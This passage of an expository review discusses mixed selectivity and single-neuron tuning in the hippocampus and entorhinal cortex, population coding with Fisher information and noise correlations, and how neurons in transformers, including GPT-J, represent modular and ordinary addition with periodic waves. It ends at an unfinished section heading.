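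They fitted the weights by maximum likelihood, with a penalty for large differences between neighbouring bins, and scored each model on held-out data in ten rounds of cross-validation. They started with the best single variable, then tried each pair containing it and kept the best pair only if it predicted the held-out spikes significantly better than the single variable alone. They used the same rule to add a third and fourth variable, and left a cell unclassified if its chosen model did no better than a constant firing rate.

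This model would miss an XOR neuron. It has weights for each variable but none for particular combinations, so its best fit to the last neuron in the table is 5 spikes per second in all four conditions. A separate weight for every combination of position and direction would fix this, but there are 7,200 combinations, and in a 40-minute session the animal spends an average of a third of a second in each.

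### What the model found in the entorhinal cortex

Hardcastle and colleagues classified 332 of the 794 cells (42%) using the conventional scores for grid, border, head-direction and speed cells. Using the model, they found that 561 cells (71%) encoded position, head direction or speed. The comparison favours the model, because it used a 5% significance level while the scores used the 99th percentile of shuffled data, but lowering the scores' threshold to the 95th percentile didn't change the overall result.

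Many of the additional cells had tuning curves with unexpected shapes. Some had a few irregular firing fields, some had several preferred headings, and some fired less as the animal ran faster. Dropping assumptions about shape therefore explains part of the larger total, and it would have helped even with one variable at a time.

The model also missed 49 of the 332 cells that the scores had picked out. Their tuning was less stable over the session, so weights fitted to one part of the recording predicted the rest less well, but a score computed from the whole session can still be high. Some of the 49 may have been scored as tuned by mistake, and others may have had real tuning that changed.

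The difference was larger for mixed selectivity. Only 54 cells (7%) passed the thresholds for two or more scores, but the model assigned at least two of the three navigational variables to 292 cells (37%). Among the cells that both methods detected, the model assigned multiple variables to 80% of head-direction cells and 86% of border cells, but only 42% of grid cells. Position usually contributed most to the predictions, and the relative contributions of the variables varied continuously from cell to cell, without clear groups.

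Tuning also changed with speed, which a single set of weights can't capture. Hardcastle and colleagues compared fast and slow running after matching the number of spikes and the positions and headings sampled. Of 234 cells that gave consistent results, 177 encoded position or direction during slow running and 223 during fast running. The number that encoded both rose from 62 to 99, a change that a position map averaged over all speeds doesn't show.

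To test whether mixed cells are more useful than single-variable cells for estimating the animal's state, the researchers simulated spikes from the fitted models and estimated the state from 400 milliseconds of activity. They used 269 mixed cells in one test and 269 single-variable cells in the other.

| Average error | Mixed cells | Single-variable cells |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 2.44 cm | 4.51 cm |
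| Head direction | 15° | 29.8° |
| Speed | 4.1 cm/s | 4.1 cm/s |

The two groups had equal numbers of cells, but more of the mixed cells encoded each variable. By the paper's counts, 164 of the single-variable cells encoded position, compared with about 237 in a typical sample of 269 mixed cells. For head direction, the numbers were 56 and about 182. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of informative cells, this difference alone would make the single-variable error 1.2 times as large as the mixed-cell error for position and 1.8 times as large for direction. The actual ratios were 1.8 for position and 2.0 for direction.

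By this rough estimate, most of the advantage for direction comes from having more cells that carry the signal, but the advantage for position needs another explanation. For speed, the estimate predicts a large advantage, but there was none. Mixing helps by letting each cell carry several signals, but this benefit doesn't require the signals to interact. The decoder used the exact model that had generated the spikes, so its errors are probably smaller than they would be with real recordings.

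### Marmosets

Mixed selectivity was even more common in a study of marmosets, which are small monkeys. Piza, Corrigan and colleagues recorded 331 neurons in the hippocampus of two marmosets moving freely through a three-dimensional maze (*Primacy of vision shapes behavioral strategies and neural substrates of spatial navigation*, 2024). They used a generalized additive model, which fits a smooth curve for each variable instead of a separate weight for each bin. Of the 174 neurons that encoded at least one variable, 162 (93%) encoded more than one.

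This total combines two analyses. The first tested 204 probable pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the hippocampus, for encoding of place, head direction and view (the point on the maze walls that the animal faced). Seventy-three cells encoded at least one variable, and 67 of these encoded more than one, including 53 that encoded all three. None encoded place alone. The second analysis tested 127 probable inhibitory cells for encoding of running speed and the speed of head rotation. It found that 101 cells encoded at least one variable, and 95 of these encoded both.

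But the variables were closely related. Piza and colleagues calculated view by extending a line from the animal's head to the wall, so place and head direction together determine view. If a cell responds only to view but the fitted view curve is slightly wrong, adding place and head direction to the model can correct part of the error, and the cell will appear to encode all three. The two speeds were also related, since the marmosets made 80% of their rapid head movements while their bodies were still.

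Unlike in the mice, the additive model was stricter here than the conventional score. By spatial information, 159 of the 204 probable pyramidal cells were selective for view, but according to the model, only 73 encoded any variable. The 93% therefore applies only to those 73 cells.

### Could the counts be too high?

Fitting variables together can correct omitted-variable bias, but a flexible model can also find tuning to variables that have no effect on the neuron. In *Efficient estimation of neural tuning during naturalistic behavior*, Balzani, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues tested this on artificial neurons. A standard regression model with one overall penalty on the size of its weights often produced substantial false tuning curves for irrelevant variables.

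Their own additive model has a separate smoothness penalty for each variable, learned from the data. They then test whether each fitted curve differs from zero. This test correctly rejected irrelevant variables even when they had a correlation of 0.7 with variables that did affect the neuron.

Under this model, 90% of the units in a monkey's prefrontal cortex still had mixed selectivity during virtual navigation. The model had 15 kinds of input, and the default significance level was 1%. If the tests were independent, a unit that responded to only one input would have about a 13% chance of appearing to respond to at least one other, so chance can't explain the 90%.

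But a significant effect can be very small. A 90-minute session contains 900,000 of the 6-millisecond steps that Balzani and colleagues used, enough to detect slight influences. *Coding of latent variables in sensory, parietal, and frontal cortices* reports an average held-out pseudo-R² (a version of R² for spike counts) of only 0.072 for the same kind of model. Even a correct model scores low on such short steps because single spikes are unpredictable, so this figure doesn't show that the tuning is weak. Still, a count of significant variables should come with the size of each effect.

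Another way to measure false positives is to scramble one variable in time and repeat the whole analysis, as *Mouse entorhinal cortex encodes a diverse repertoire of self-motion signals* did with a linear-nonlinear model. This shows how often the search selects that variable because of noise alone. But scrambling also removes the variable's correlation with the others, and that correlation is the more worrying source of false positives. A better way to check for errors caused by correlation would be to simulate spikes from a one-variable model along the animal's real path and count how often the search adds a second variable.

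Even that check works only if the experimenter has chosen the right variable. Suppose a cell responds only to where the animal will be in a fifth of a second, and its field lies along the north wall. It fires as the animal runs towards the wall and stops as the animal turns to leave, so at the same spot it fires more when the animal faces north. A model with only current position and heading would classify the cell as mixed. Hardcastle and colleagues tested time shifts of 240 milliseconds or more and found that current values predicted many cells' firing better, but this doesn't rule out shorter shifts, or shifts of any length in the remaining cells.

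Mixed selectivity also appears in experiments that set the variables independently. Li, Flesch and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of 2D Self-Centered Plans and World-Centered Positions*, trained rats to move between seven ports on a wall. The rats moved in each direction from several starting points, so direction didn't determine position. Single neurons in the frontal cortex still responded to both, and were best described by a tuning curve for direction multiplied by an effect of the rat's current position. The maze task of Kira and colleagues also used all four combinations of its two cues. Correlated behaviour therefore can't account for mixed selectivity in general, though it may inflate the counts from free movement.

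### Neurons that seem to encode one variable

Some neurons appear to respond to only one variable. In *Hand position fields of neurons in the premotor cortex of macaques*, 47 of the 132 cells tuned to hand position (36%) had no significant relation to the other variables tested, including the hand's speed and direction. Some of these cells may have responded to the other variables too weakly to detect. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes prefrontal neurons in monkeys that responded only to a number, only to its order or only to the decision, alongside neurons with mixed selectivity.

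The proportion also depends on the brain area. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found nonlinear mixing more often in monkeys' prefrontal cortex than in their parietal cortex, which lies further back in the brain (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*).

The strongest challenge to random mixing comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables* (2019), Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues recorded neurons there while rats made decisions that depended on both perception and reward. The neurons fell into distinct groups, each corresponding to one variable in a model of the rats' choices.

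This doesn't necessarily contradict the reports of mixed selectivity. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* explains that "mixed" describes a single cell and "categorical" describes a population. If every cell responds to the same weighted sum of two variables, all the cells are mixed but the population forms one category. If the weights vary continuously from cell to cell, as the contributions did in the entorhinal cortex, the cells don't form categories.

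A decision variable can combine quantities that the experimenter controls. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is proportional to expected reward, which is the size of a reward multiplied by its probability. Its responses fall on one straight line when plotted against expected reward. If they are plotted against size instead, the line is steeper when the reward is likely than when it is unlikely, and the average over all probabilities may not match the line for any one probability.

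## Do the cells with the clearest tuning carry the most information?

A brain area that uses the animal's position receives spikes from many place cells at once. In a population code like this, how much information a cell adds depends on its tuning curve, its noise, and what the other cells already provide. A cell with a flat tuning curve can therefore add much more than one with a clear bump.

Decoding means estimating a variable from the activity of the population. Suppose cell i has the tuning curve f_i(s) and fires n_i spikes in T seconds. If the spikes are Poisson and independent between cells, the maximum likelihood decoder chooses the position s that maximizes

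Σ n_i · log f_i(s) − T · Σ f_i(s).

When Gaussian fields of equal height and width cover a track evenly, the second sum is about the same everywhere, and the best estimate is the average of the field centres, weighted by each cell's spike count. If cells with fields at 40, 60 and 80 cm fire one, four and three spikes and the rest are silent, the estimate is 65 cm. A Bayesian decoder averages all possible positions, weighting each by its probability given the spikes. This minimizes the expected squared error, as Wu and colleagues explain for their model of place fields. Many experimenters instead use a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the cells' activity with weights fitted to data.

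### A cell is most informative beside its peak

Fisher information measures how well a decoder can detect small changes in s. If an animal moves by 1 cm, a cell's expected spike count over one second changes by the slope of its tuning curve, f'(s). The standard deviation of a Poisson count is √f(s). Dividing the change by the noise and squaring gives f'(s)²/f(s), and for independent cells these values add up, as Kriegeskorte and Wei describe:

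J(s) = Σ f_i'(s)² / f_i(s).

After T seconds, the standard error of an unbiased decoder can't be smaller than 1/√(J·T).

Take a place cell that peaks at 10 Hz and has a Gaussian field with a width (standard deviation) of 20 cm. At a distance d from the centre of the field, its information is

J = 10 · (d²/20⁴) · exp(−d² / (2 · 20²)).

| Distance from the peak | 0 cm | 10 cm | 20 cm | 28 cm | 40 cm | 60 cm |
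|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate (Hz) | 10 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Information in one second (per cm²) | 0 | 0.0055 | 0.0152 | 0.0184 | 0.0135 | 0.0025 |
| Smallest error (cm) | none | 13.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 20 |

The cell carries no information about small shifts at its peak, because the curve is flat there. The curve is steepest one width from the peak, at 20 cm, but the information is highest at √2 widths, or 28 cm. The slope there is 14% lower than at the steepest point, but the firing rate is 39% lower, and the lower noise outweighs the shallower slope. The errors in the table assume that the decoder starts with a rough estimate of the animal's position, because one cell's firing rate can't distinguish between the two sides of its field.

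Now suppose fields like this one are spaced 5 cm apart. Together the cells fire about 100 spikes per second wherever the animal is, and J is 0.25 per cm². The smallest possible error is 2 cm after one second and 6.3 cm after a tenth of a second. Each spike works like a separate measurement with an error of 20 cm, and averaging 100 of them divides that error by ten.

On a track, halving the width of the fields doubles the Fisher information, as long as the fields still cover the track. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that width makes no difference on a two-dimensional floor, because halving it quadruples the information from each active cell but leaves only a quarter as many cells active.

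Fisher information is less useful when noise is high. At its peak, the example cell fires an average of half a spike in a twentieth of a second, so a single count can't be used to detect a shift of a few centimetres. But a spike still makes it likely that the animal is near the centre of the field. Butts and Goldman measured how much, on average, a cell's response to a given stimulus narrows the range of possible stimuli. For a V1 cell with the sample's average firing rate, this was highest at the preferred orientation. For a cell firing three times as much, it was highest near the steep flanks of the tuning curve and almost as high at the peak.

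Other cells make up for some of a neuron's noise. Butts and Goldman also modelled four wind-detecting neurons in the cricket. One of these neurons, taken alone, was most informative at the peak of its tuning curve when they tripled the measured noise. The information it added to the other three was greatest at the peak only when they raised the noise to five times the measured level. So the stimulus that a cell encodes best can change without any change in its tuning curve.

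### Noise that cells share

Cells in the same area often fire more than usual, or less than usual, on the same trials. The information then no longer adds up cell by cell. The usual measure is linear Fisher information, which limits how precisely a linear decoder can work:

J = f'ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f',

where f' is the list of the cells' slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise.

Suppose two cells have slopes of magnitude 1, noise variances of 1, and a noise correlation of c. If the slopes have the same sign, J is 2/(1 + c). If they have opposite signs, J is 2/(1 − c), because subtracting one response from the other removes the shared noise and keeps the signal. With c = 0.2, J is 1.67 for slopes of the same sign and 2.5 for slopes of opposite signs, compared with 2 for independent cells.

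For N cells with equal slopes, J is N/(1 + (N − 1)c). With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred cells provide as much information as 9.2 independent ones, and no number of cells can provide as much as 11. Real cells have different slopes, so a decoder can cancel much of this noise. The noise it can't cancel is the kind that changes the whole population's activity exactly as a real change in s would. If such noise has a variance of ε, in the units of s squared, and the other noise alone would allow information J₀, then

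J = J₀ / (1 + εJ₀),

which never exceeds 1/ε. If the signal reaching the place cells is itself wrong by 5 cm from moment to moment, for example, no decoder that uses only those cells' current activity can reduce the error below 5 cm.

Hazon, Minces and colleagues (2022), in *Noise correlations in neural ensemble activity*, looked for such a limit in CA1, a part of the hippocampus. They recorded 151 to 497 cells at a time in 12 mice running along a 120 cm track. The median decoding error was 9.4 cm. When they shuffled each cell's trials separately, which keeps its tuning curve but removes the shared noise, the error fell to 5.2 cm. They estimated that the error levels off at about 10 cm, with about 350 to 1,400 cells depending on the mouse.

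The higher of those numbers are extrapolations, since no recording had more than 497 cells. The fitted formula also levels off by design, so it is better suited to estimating where a limit lies than to showing that one exists.

Researchers disagree about such limits in mouse V1 too. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* found signs of a limit in recordings of hundreds of cells. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, analysed recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 cells per mouse and found none. The largest components of the shared noise overlapped with the signal, but not enough to stop the information from growing. In one mouse it grew roughly in proportion to N^0.52, where N is the number of cells, so doubling N raised it by 43% instead of 100%. The conclusion that there is no limit also extrapolates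 beyond the recorded cells, and it may not apply to the hippocampus. On either view, how much information a cell carries alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to thousands of others.

### How a cell without tuning can help

Suppose one cell's response is position plus running speed, in suitable units, and a second cell's response is running speed alone. If speed is unrelated to position, the second cell has a flat tuning curve for position, but subtracting its response from the first cell's gives the position exactly. In the formula above, a tuned cell with a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1 has J = 1. Adding an untuned cell whose noise has a correlation of 0.9 with the tuned cell's raises J to 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3.

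In *A Distributed Neural Code in the Dentate Gyrus and in CA1*, Stefanini, Kushnir and colleagues (2020) described an example of this kind and tested how much untuned cells matter in mice exploring a box. They recorded 1,109 cells in the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus, and 863 in CA1. Using a shuffle test on spatial information, they classified 32% of the dentate gyrus cells and 4% of the CA1 cells as place cells. The CA1 figure is unusually low, partly because the recordings included many cells that were rarely active.

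The researchers divided the floor into 64 regions and repeatedly trained a linear decoder on nine minutes of activity, testing it on a tenth minute. They then ranked the cells by the weights the decoder gave them. Cells with more significant spatial tuning tended to rank higher, but some non-place cells were among the most important and some place cells were among the least. Using only the non-place cells, the decoder still predicted position better than chance in both brain areas.

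Some of those non-place cells were probably tuned too weakly to pass the test. If two cells fire at the same rate but one has a tuning curve with a tenth of the slope, that cell carries a hundredth of the Fisher information. A hundred such cells with independent noise would together carry as much information as the well-tuned cell, although each might look untuned. The decoding result therefore shows that applying a threshold to single cells discards useful information, and it could occur even if every cell were at least weakly tuned.

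The raw spatial information score was an even worse guide to a cell's importance to the decoder. The two were negatively correlated, because the score is biased towards cells that fire rarely. Subtracting each cell's shuffled score made the correlation positive. A cell's overall activity was also strongly correlated with its importance.

Stefanini and colleagues then removed the shared noise by shuffling, as Hazon and colleagues did later, but got the opposite result in CA1, where decoding became about 20% worse. Shuffling had almost no effect in the dentate gyrus. The CA1 results may differ because mice in an open box pass through the same place at many headings and speeds, so part of the "noise" reflects these variables and a decoder can correct for it. On a narrow track there is less of this variation. But the experiments also differed in other ways, and neither settles whether shared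 noise in CA1 generally helps or harms decoding.

Some evidence also favours place cells. *The dentate gyrus efficiently converges LEC and MEC inputs* (2026) concludes that place cells in the dentate gyrus determine how precisely the area encodes position.

### The same distances from different tuning curves

A population's response to one stimulus is a point in a space with one axis for each cell. Neuroscientists call the distances between the points for different stimuli the representational geometry. Tuning curves determine this geometry, but many sets of tuning curves can produce the same geometry. The table shows two invented populations, with firing rates in Hz at four positions on a track.

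| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cell D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Cell E | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cell F | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cell G | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell H | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Cells A to D are ideal place cells. In the second population, cell E is untuned and each of the other cells fires at two positions. But the distance between the responses to any two positions is √200, or 14.1 Hz, in both populations. The second population is a rotated copy of the first, with a constant added to keep the rates from being negative. The rotation changes every tuning curve but preserves the distances. For example, F = (A − B + C − D)/2 + 5.

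If the noise is the same in every direction, a linear decoder can find the position equally well from either population, because it can undo the rotation by changing its weights. Kriegeskorte and Wei also assume this kind of noise. The assumption fails for Poisson spikes, whose noise depends on the firing rate. The second population also fires two to four times as many spikes, which uses more energy.

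Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, tested whether two networks trained on the same task develop similar single units. They paired the units of the two networks so that their tuning curves were as similar as possible. When the networks have different numbers of units, the method can split one unit's match between several others. In deep layers of both artificial and biological networks, the units matched better than chance. If only geometry mattered, the networks would have no reason to develop similar units, so this result suggests that their tuning isn't just an arbitrary choice of rotation.

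In a network with only linear layers, the choice of axes would be arbitrary, because multiplying the first layer by any rotation and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged (*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, 2023). A nonlinearity such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so rotating its inputs usually changes what the network computes. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a proof that, for sufficiently small networks solving a sufficiently hard task, similar geometry in neighbouring layers forces the single units to agree as well. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026) argues that biological constraints can have a similar effect, so that single-cell tuning sometimes reveals the algorithm a brain uses. Neither argument implies that the units with the simplest curves matter most.

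### Place cells in networks that recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) argued more broadly against classifying cells by their tuning. They built a virtual room and took pictures from 289 positions on a square grid, facing 24 directions at each, for 6,936 views. They showed these views to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, all designed to recognise objects in photographs and none trained to navigate. They tested each network both after training and with random weights.

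They then kept the networks' weights fixed and fitted linear decoders to the units' activations to estimate position, heading and distance to the nearest wall. Every network, including the untrained ones, did better than guessing without the image when tested on views from positions left out of the fitting. The untrained VGG-16 did worse than the trained one.

Many units in the networks met criteria that neuroscientists use for place, head-direction and border cells, and most units in VGG-16 met more than one. To test whether these units mattered for decoding, Luo and colleagues ranked them by their scores, removed more and more of the highest-scoring ones and refitted the decoder each time. Decoding got only slightly worse, about as much as when they removed the same number of units at random. It got much worse when they removed the units with the largest decoder weights, though a good deal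 of spatial information still remained.

The untrained networks are the most useful part of the study. Nearby positions give similar views, so even a random function of the view tends to change smoothly across the floor. If a unit's nonlinearity then sets the low values to zero, the remaining activity can form one or two compact patches that look like place fields. A shuffle test wouldn't flag these units as false, because their tuning to position is real even though the network didn't learn it.

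Shuffled data therefore shows how many units would pass a tuning test by chance, while an untrained network shows how many would pass without training. Suppose 40% of a trained network's units pass a test for place cells, 35% pass in the untrained network and 1% pass after shuffling. Almost all of the passing units are truly tuned, but their share is only five percentage points higher than in the untrained network. Training could still have changed which units are tuned or what they are used for, so this difference doesn't measure everything the network learned.

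Luo and colleagues conclude that these cell types are inevitable in complex networks, unnecessary for spatial cognition and a distraction for neuroscience. They cite a 2021 study by Nayebi and colleagues for the view that the standard types may be no more important than irregular cells in explaining activity in the entorhinal cortex. Irregular cells there can be reliable, since most cells that passed Diehl and colleagues' stability test had no grid or border pattern.

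### The reviewers' objections

The journal *eLife* published the paper with its reviews. Its assessment called the findings "important" but the direct evidence for the conclusion "incomplete". The reviewers of *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raised several objections:

- The walls of the virtual room had distinctive features in each direction, which may have made position unusually easy to read from the image.
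- In rodents, the spatial cell types persist in the dark, when a network that depends on images would have nothing to work with.
- The study left out grid cells, whose pattern is harder to explain as a response to a view.
- Most of the tuned units also depended strongly on heading, while many place cells in animals don't. The head-direction units also varied with position more than real head-direction cells do.
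- The criteria seemed less strict than those commonly used for real cells.

One reviewer accepted the networks as a null hypothesis but said the next step is to test whether real brains have more spatially tuned cells, or more reliable ones, than the networks do. The study didn't make that comparison. The reviewer also noted that the case for place cells rests partly on experiments that manipulate the cells directly, which the paper doesn't discuss.

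Luo and colleagues replied that they had never meant the networks as models of the brain. They described the work as a cautionary tale, in which a system with no spatial purpose passes the usual tests. Another reviewer had objected that spatial errors guided the training. Their reply to this is convincing, because those errors affected only the decoder, and the untrained networks contained spatial units too. Luo and colleagues planned to blur the images to resemble a rodent's vision, vary the room and test whether the units' fields change as place cells' do. The version that *eLife* published in August 2024 doesn't include these changes, and the journal labels it "Not revised".

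I think the evidence supports the warning that a unit can meet the criteria for a place cell without belonging to a system for navigation. I don't think it supports the paper's title, because it doesn't show that place cells in the hippocampus are unnecessary.

### What removing units can show

The removal experiment also doesn't show whether the network needs the removed units, because the researchers fitted a new decoder after every removal. Suppose two units carry identical information about position, and the next layer of the network takes input only from the first. Removing the first unit would stop the network from using position, but a decoder fitted to the second would work just as well as before, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the first unit was unnecessary.

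The opposite mistake is also possible, because a decoder may give a large weight to a unit whose output the rest of the network ignores. Decoding after removing units shows what information remains in the others, but not what the network itself uses. In this case the networks had been trained to recognise objects or not trained at all, so they did no navigation that removing units could disrupt.

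A stronger test would use a network that navigates. The experimenter would remove its best-tuned units without changing the other weights, then measure how often the network still reached its goal. The control would be to remove randomly chosen units that were equally active, because a cell that fires more tends to contribute more whatever the shape of its tuning curve, as the hippocampal recordings showed.

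## Which formulas have been fitted to neurons in networks that do arithmetic?

A network that only adds two numbers is much easier to study than a brain, because the answer depends on just two variables and the experimenter can run every possible pair. The experimenter still has to find the right formula and decide which variable to plot the response against.

The best-studied case is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

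They then fitted a formula to each neuron's activation. For inputs a and b and a whole number k, called the frequency, write

x = 2πka/113 and y = 2πkb/113.

The angle x goes around the circle k times as a runs through its 113 values. The formula is a degree-2 polynomial in cos x, sin x, cos y and sin y, so it contains these four waves, their squares and their products, each with a fitted coefficient. The formula explained over 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons, using a single frequency for each neuron. The network used only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

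Overfitting can't explain this, because the polynomial has at most 13 free coefficients, and fitting it to 12,769 random values would give an R² of about 0.001.

### Why products of waves?

The products matter because of a trigonometric identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

The left side depends only on the sum of the two numbers, and the right side is a degree-2 polynomial in waves of each number separately. A network that represents a and b as waves can therefore get a wave of their sum by multiplying. It scores a candidate answer c by computing cos(x + y − z), where z = 2πkc/113. The score is largest when c is the correct answer.

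A single frequency can give a wrong answer nearly the same score as the correct one. With k = 14, eight steps make almost exactly one full turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 out of 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the fitted values. The network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by 3% and its accuracy didn't change. When they kept only the waves in a + b, the loss fell by 77%. Both changes were very small in absolute terms because the loss was already tiny, but they suggest that the network gets its answers from the waves in a + b.

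A one-variable tuning curve could miss such a neuron. If its activation is cos(x + y), averaging over either a or b gives zero for every value of the other, so both curves are flat, as they were for the XOR neuron. The same activations form a cosine when plotted against a + b modulo 113.

### Before and after the nonlinearity

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, fitted a simpler formula to feed-forward networks and transformers with one to four layers:

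pre-activation = cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ).

The shift φ sets where the waves peak. McCracken and colleagues fitted this formula to the pre-activation, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted theirs to the activation, which comes after the ReLU. The lack of products in this formula therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is cos x + cos y. After the ReLU sets negative values to zero, separate waves in x and y explain only 74% of the variance in the activation, while a degree-2 polynomial explains 98.6%. The same neuron would therefore fit a sum of waves before the ReLU and a degree-2 polynomial after it. The ReLU has done the multiplication, adding a term of 0.27 · cos(x + y) that was absent from the pre-activation.

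The ReLU also produces an equal amount of cos(x − y), which doesn't help with addition. Neurons with the same frequency have different shifts, so the output weights can combine them to make the waves in x + y reinforce each other and the waves in x − y cancel.

Modular addition can take fewer neurons with a sine activation than with a ReLU. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) proved that, for any fixed m, two sine neurons can add m numbers modulo p exactly. In their setting, a ReLU network needs more neurons as m grows, and at least 16 to add a thousand numbers modulo 59.

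The simple formula also fit neurons well in deeper feed-forward networks. For the later layers, McCracken and colleagues fitted a sum of such waves, with one pair for each frequency in the first layer. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace every neuron in every layer with its fit and keep 100% accuracy.

In transformers, the simple formula worked well only in the first layer. Neurons in later layers also contained waves in a + b, presumably because the first layer had added such waves to the residual stream. With terms for these waves included in the formula, the fits could again replace the neurons without reducing accuracy in much of the range tested. In narrow networks, some neurons had a weaker second frequency, but this became rarer as the layers grew wider.

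The formula also helps with a dispute about how transformers do modular addition. Earlier work had argued that they learn one of two methods. In the "Clock", attention multiplies waves to add the angles, while in the "Pizza" it adds the vectors for the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined trained networks of both supposed kinds and found almost the same geometry. For a given frequency, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the first layer's pre-activations.

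This follows from the formula when both waves have the same shift, because

cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ) = cos φ · (cos x + cos y) − sin φ · (sin x + sin y).

Every neuron of that frequency is then a mixture of the same two quantities, whatever its own shift.

### Adding numbers that have names

In *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026), a two-layer transformer has to look up a number before adding it. The inputs are sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with addition modulo 59. The transformer uses attention to find the number assigned to each variable, then passes both numbers in the sum to a single MLP. The vector entering this MLP is nearly the same for "3 + 4" as for "b + 4" when b is 3.

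A sum of two cosines, with a separate shift for each number, fits the pre-activations almost perfectly. The variable's name hardly matters by that point, so a tuning curve for these neurons should have the variable's value on its axis.

Exoo and colleagues left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, and the network still answered 99.4% of a test set of such pairs correctly. They also ran the second half of the mechanism alone, feeding the MLP a simplified input built from the two numbers, and it got all but two of 3,481 pairs right (99.94%). This test used the real MLP rather than the fitted cosines, so it supports their account of the MLP's input more than the formula for its neurons. The analysis covers only one training run.

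### A number helix in GPT-J

Small networks trained on one task might learn unusually clean waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for waves in models trained on general text, mainly GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. They gave GPT-J all 10,000 problems a + b with a and b from 0 to 99, and it solved 80.5%.

They first modelled how the residual stream represents a number a. The model uses nine functions:

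a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, hence the name "generalised helix". The period T is the distance after which a wave repeats. The wave of period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the wave of period 10 varies with the last digit.

They checked this fit with two tests that neuroscientists also use. When they fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and inserted its predictions for the other 20% into the model, those predictions still carried much of the information needed for addition. Predictions from a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order did not.

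For a neuron's pre-activation they used the same ingredients, now applied to a, b and their sum:

N(a, b) = Σ c_t · t + Σ c_(T,t) · cos(2π(t − d_(T,t))/T).

Here t stands for a, b or a + b. The first sum runs over these three quantities, and the second over all twelve combinations of a quantity with a period. The c's set the size of each term and the d's shift the waves. This gives 27 parameters, but four are redundant. One is the slope for a + b, which adds nothing to the slopes for a and b. The other three come from the waves of period 2, which each need only one parameter for whole numbers. With 23 parameters and 10,000 problems, overfitting is unlikely.

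Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the formula to 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. They picked the neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer, using gradients to avoid testing each neuron separately. This is better than picking the neurons that look most periodic, because that would have inflated the fits. The model still solved 80% of the problems when all the other neurons were fixed at their average activations.

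They then replaced the real pre-activations with the fitted ones, again holding all other neurons at their averages. The fitted pre-activations gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones, which would mean solving about 60% of the problems. The formula also fitted the more important neurons better.

### A neuron with period 10

Take an invented neuron with one term:

N = 2 · cos(2π(a + b − 3)/10).

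For 27 + 36 = 63, the expression in brackets is 60, which is six full periods, so N is 2. Adding 1 to either number moves the wave on by 36 degrees. The neuron's response depends only on the last digit of the sum:

| Last digit of a + b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −1.6 |

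Neurons like this one, with waves in a + b, are more typical of GPT-J's layers 19 to 27, which write the answer. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depend more on a and b separately. An example is

N = cos(2π(a − 3)/10) + cos(2πb/10).

This neuron's pre-activation is 2 for 23 + 40 but −1.6 for 27 + 36, although both sums are 63. The progression from separate waves to waves in the sum resembles what McCracken and colleagues found in small transformers.

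The periods also help explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose the model scores each candidate answer by adding four cosines, one for each period, with equal weights. The correct answer scores 4. An answer off by 1 loses 2.9 points, mostly because it has the wrong parity. An answer off by 10 loses only 0.19, because the cosines with periods 2, 5 and 10 are still at their maximum. In fact, 74% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the model was failing to carry a 1 from the last digits, but the pattern of errors didn't support that explanation.

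### What could be missing from the fits?

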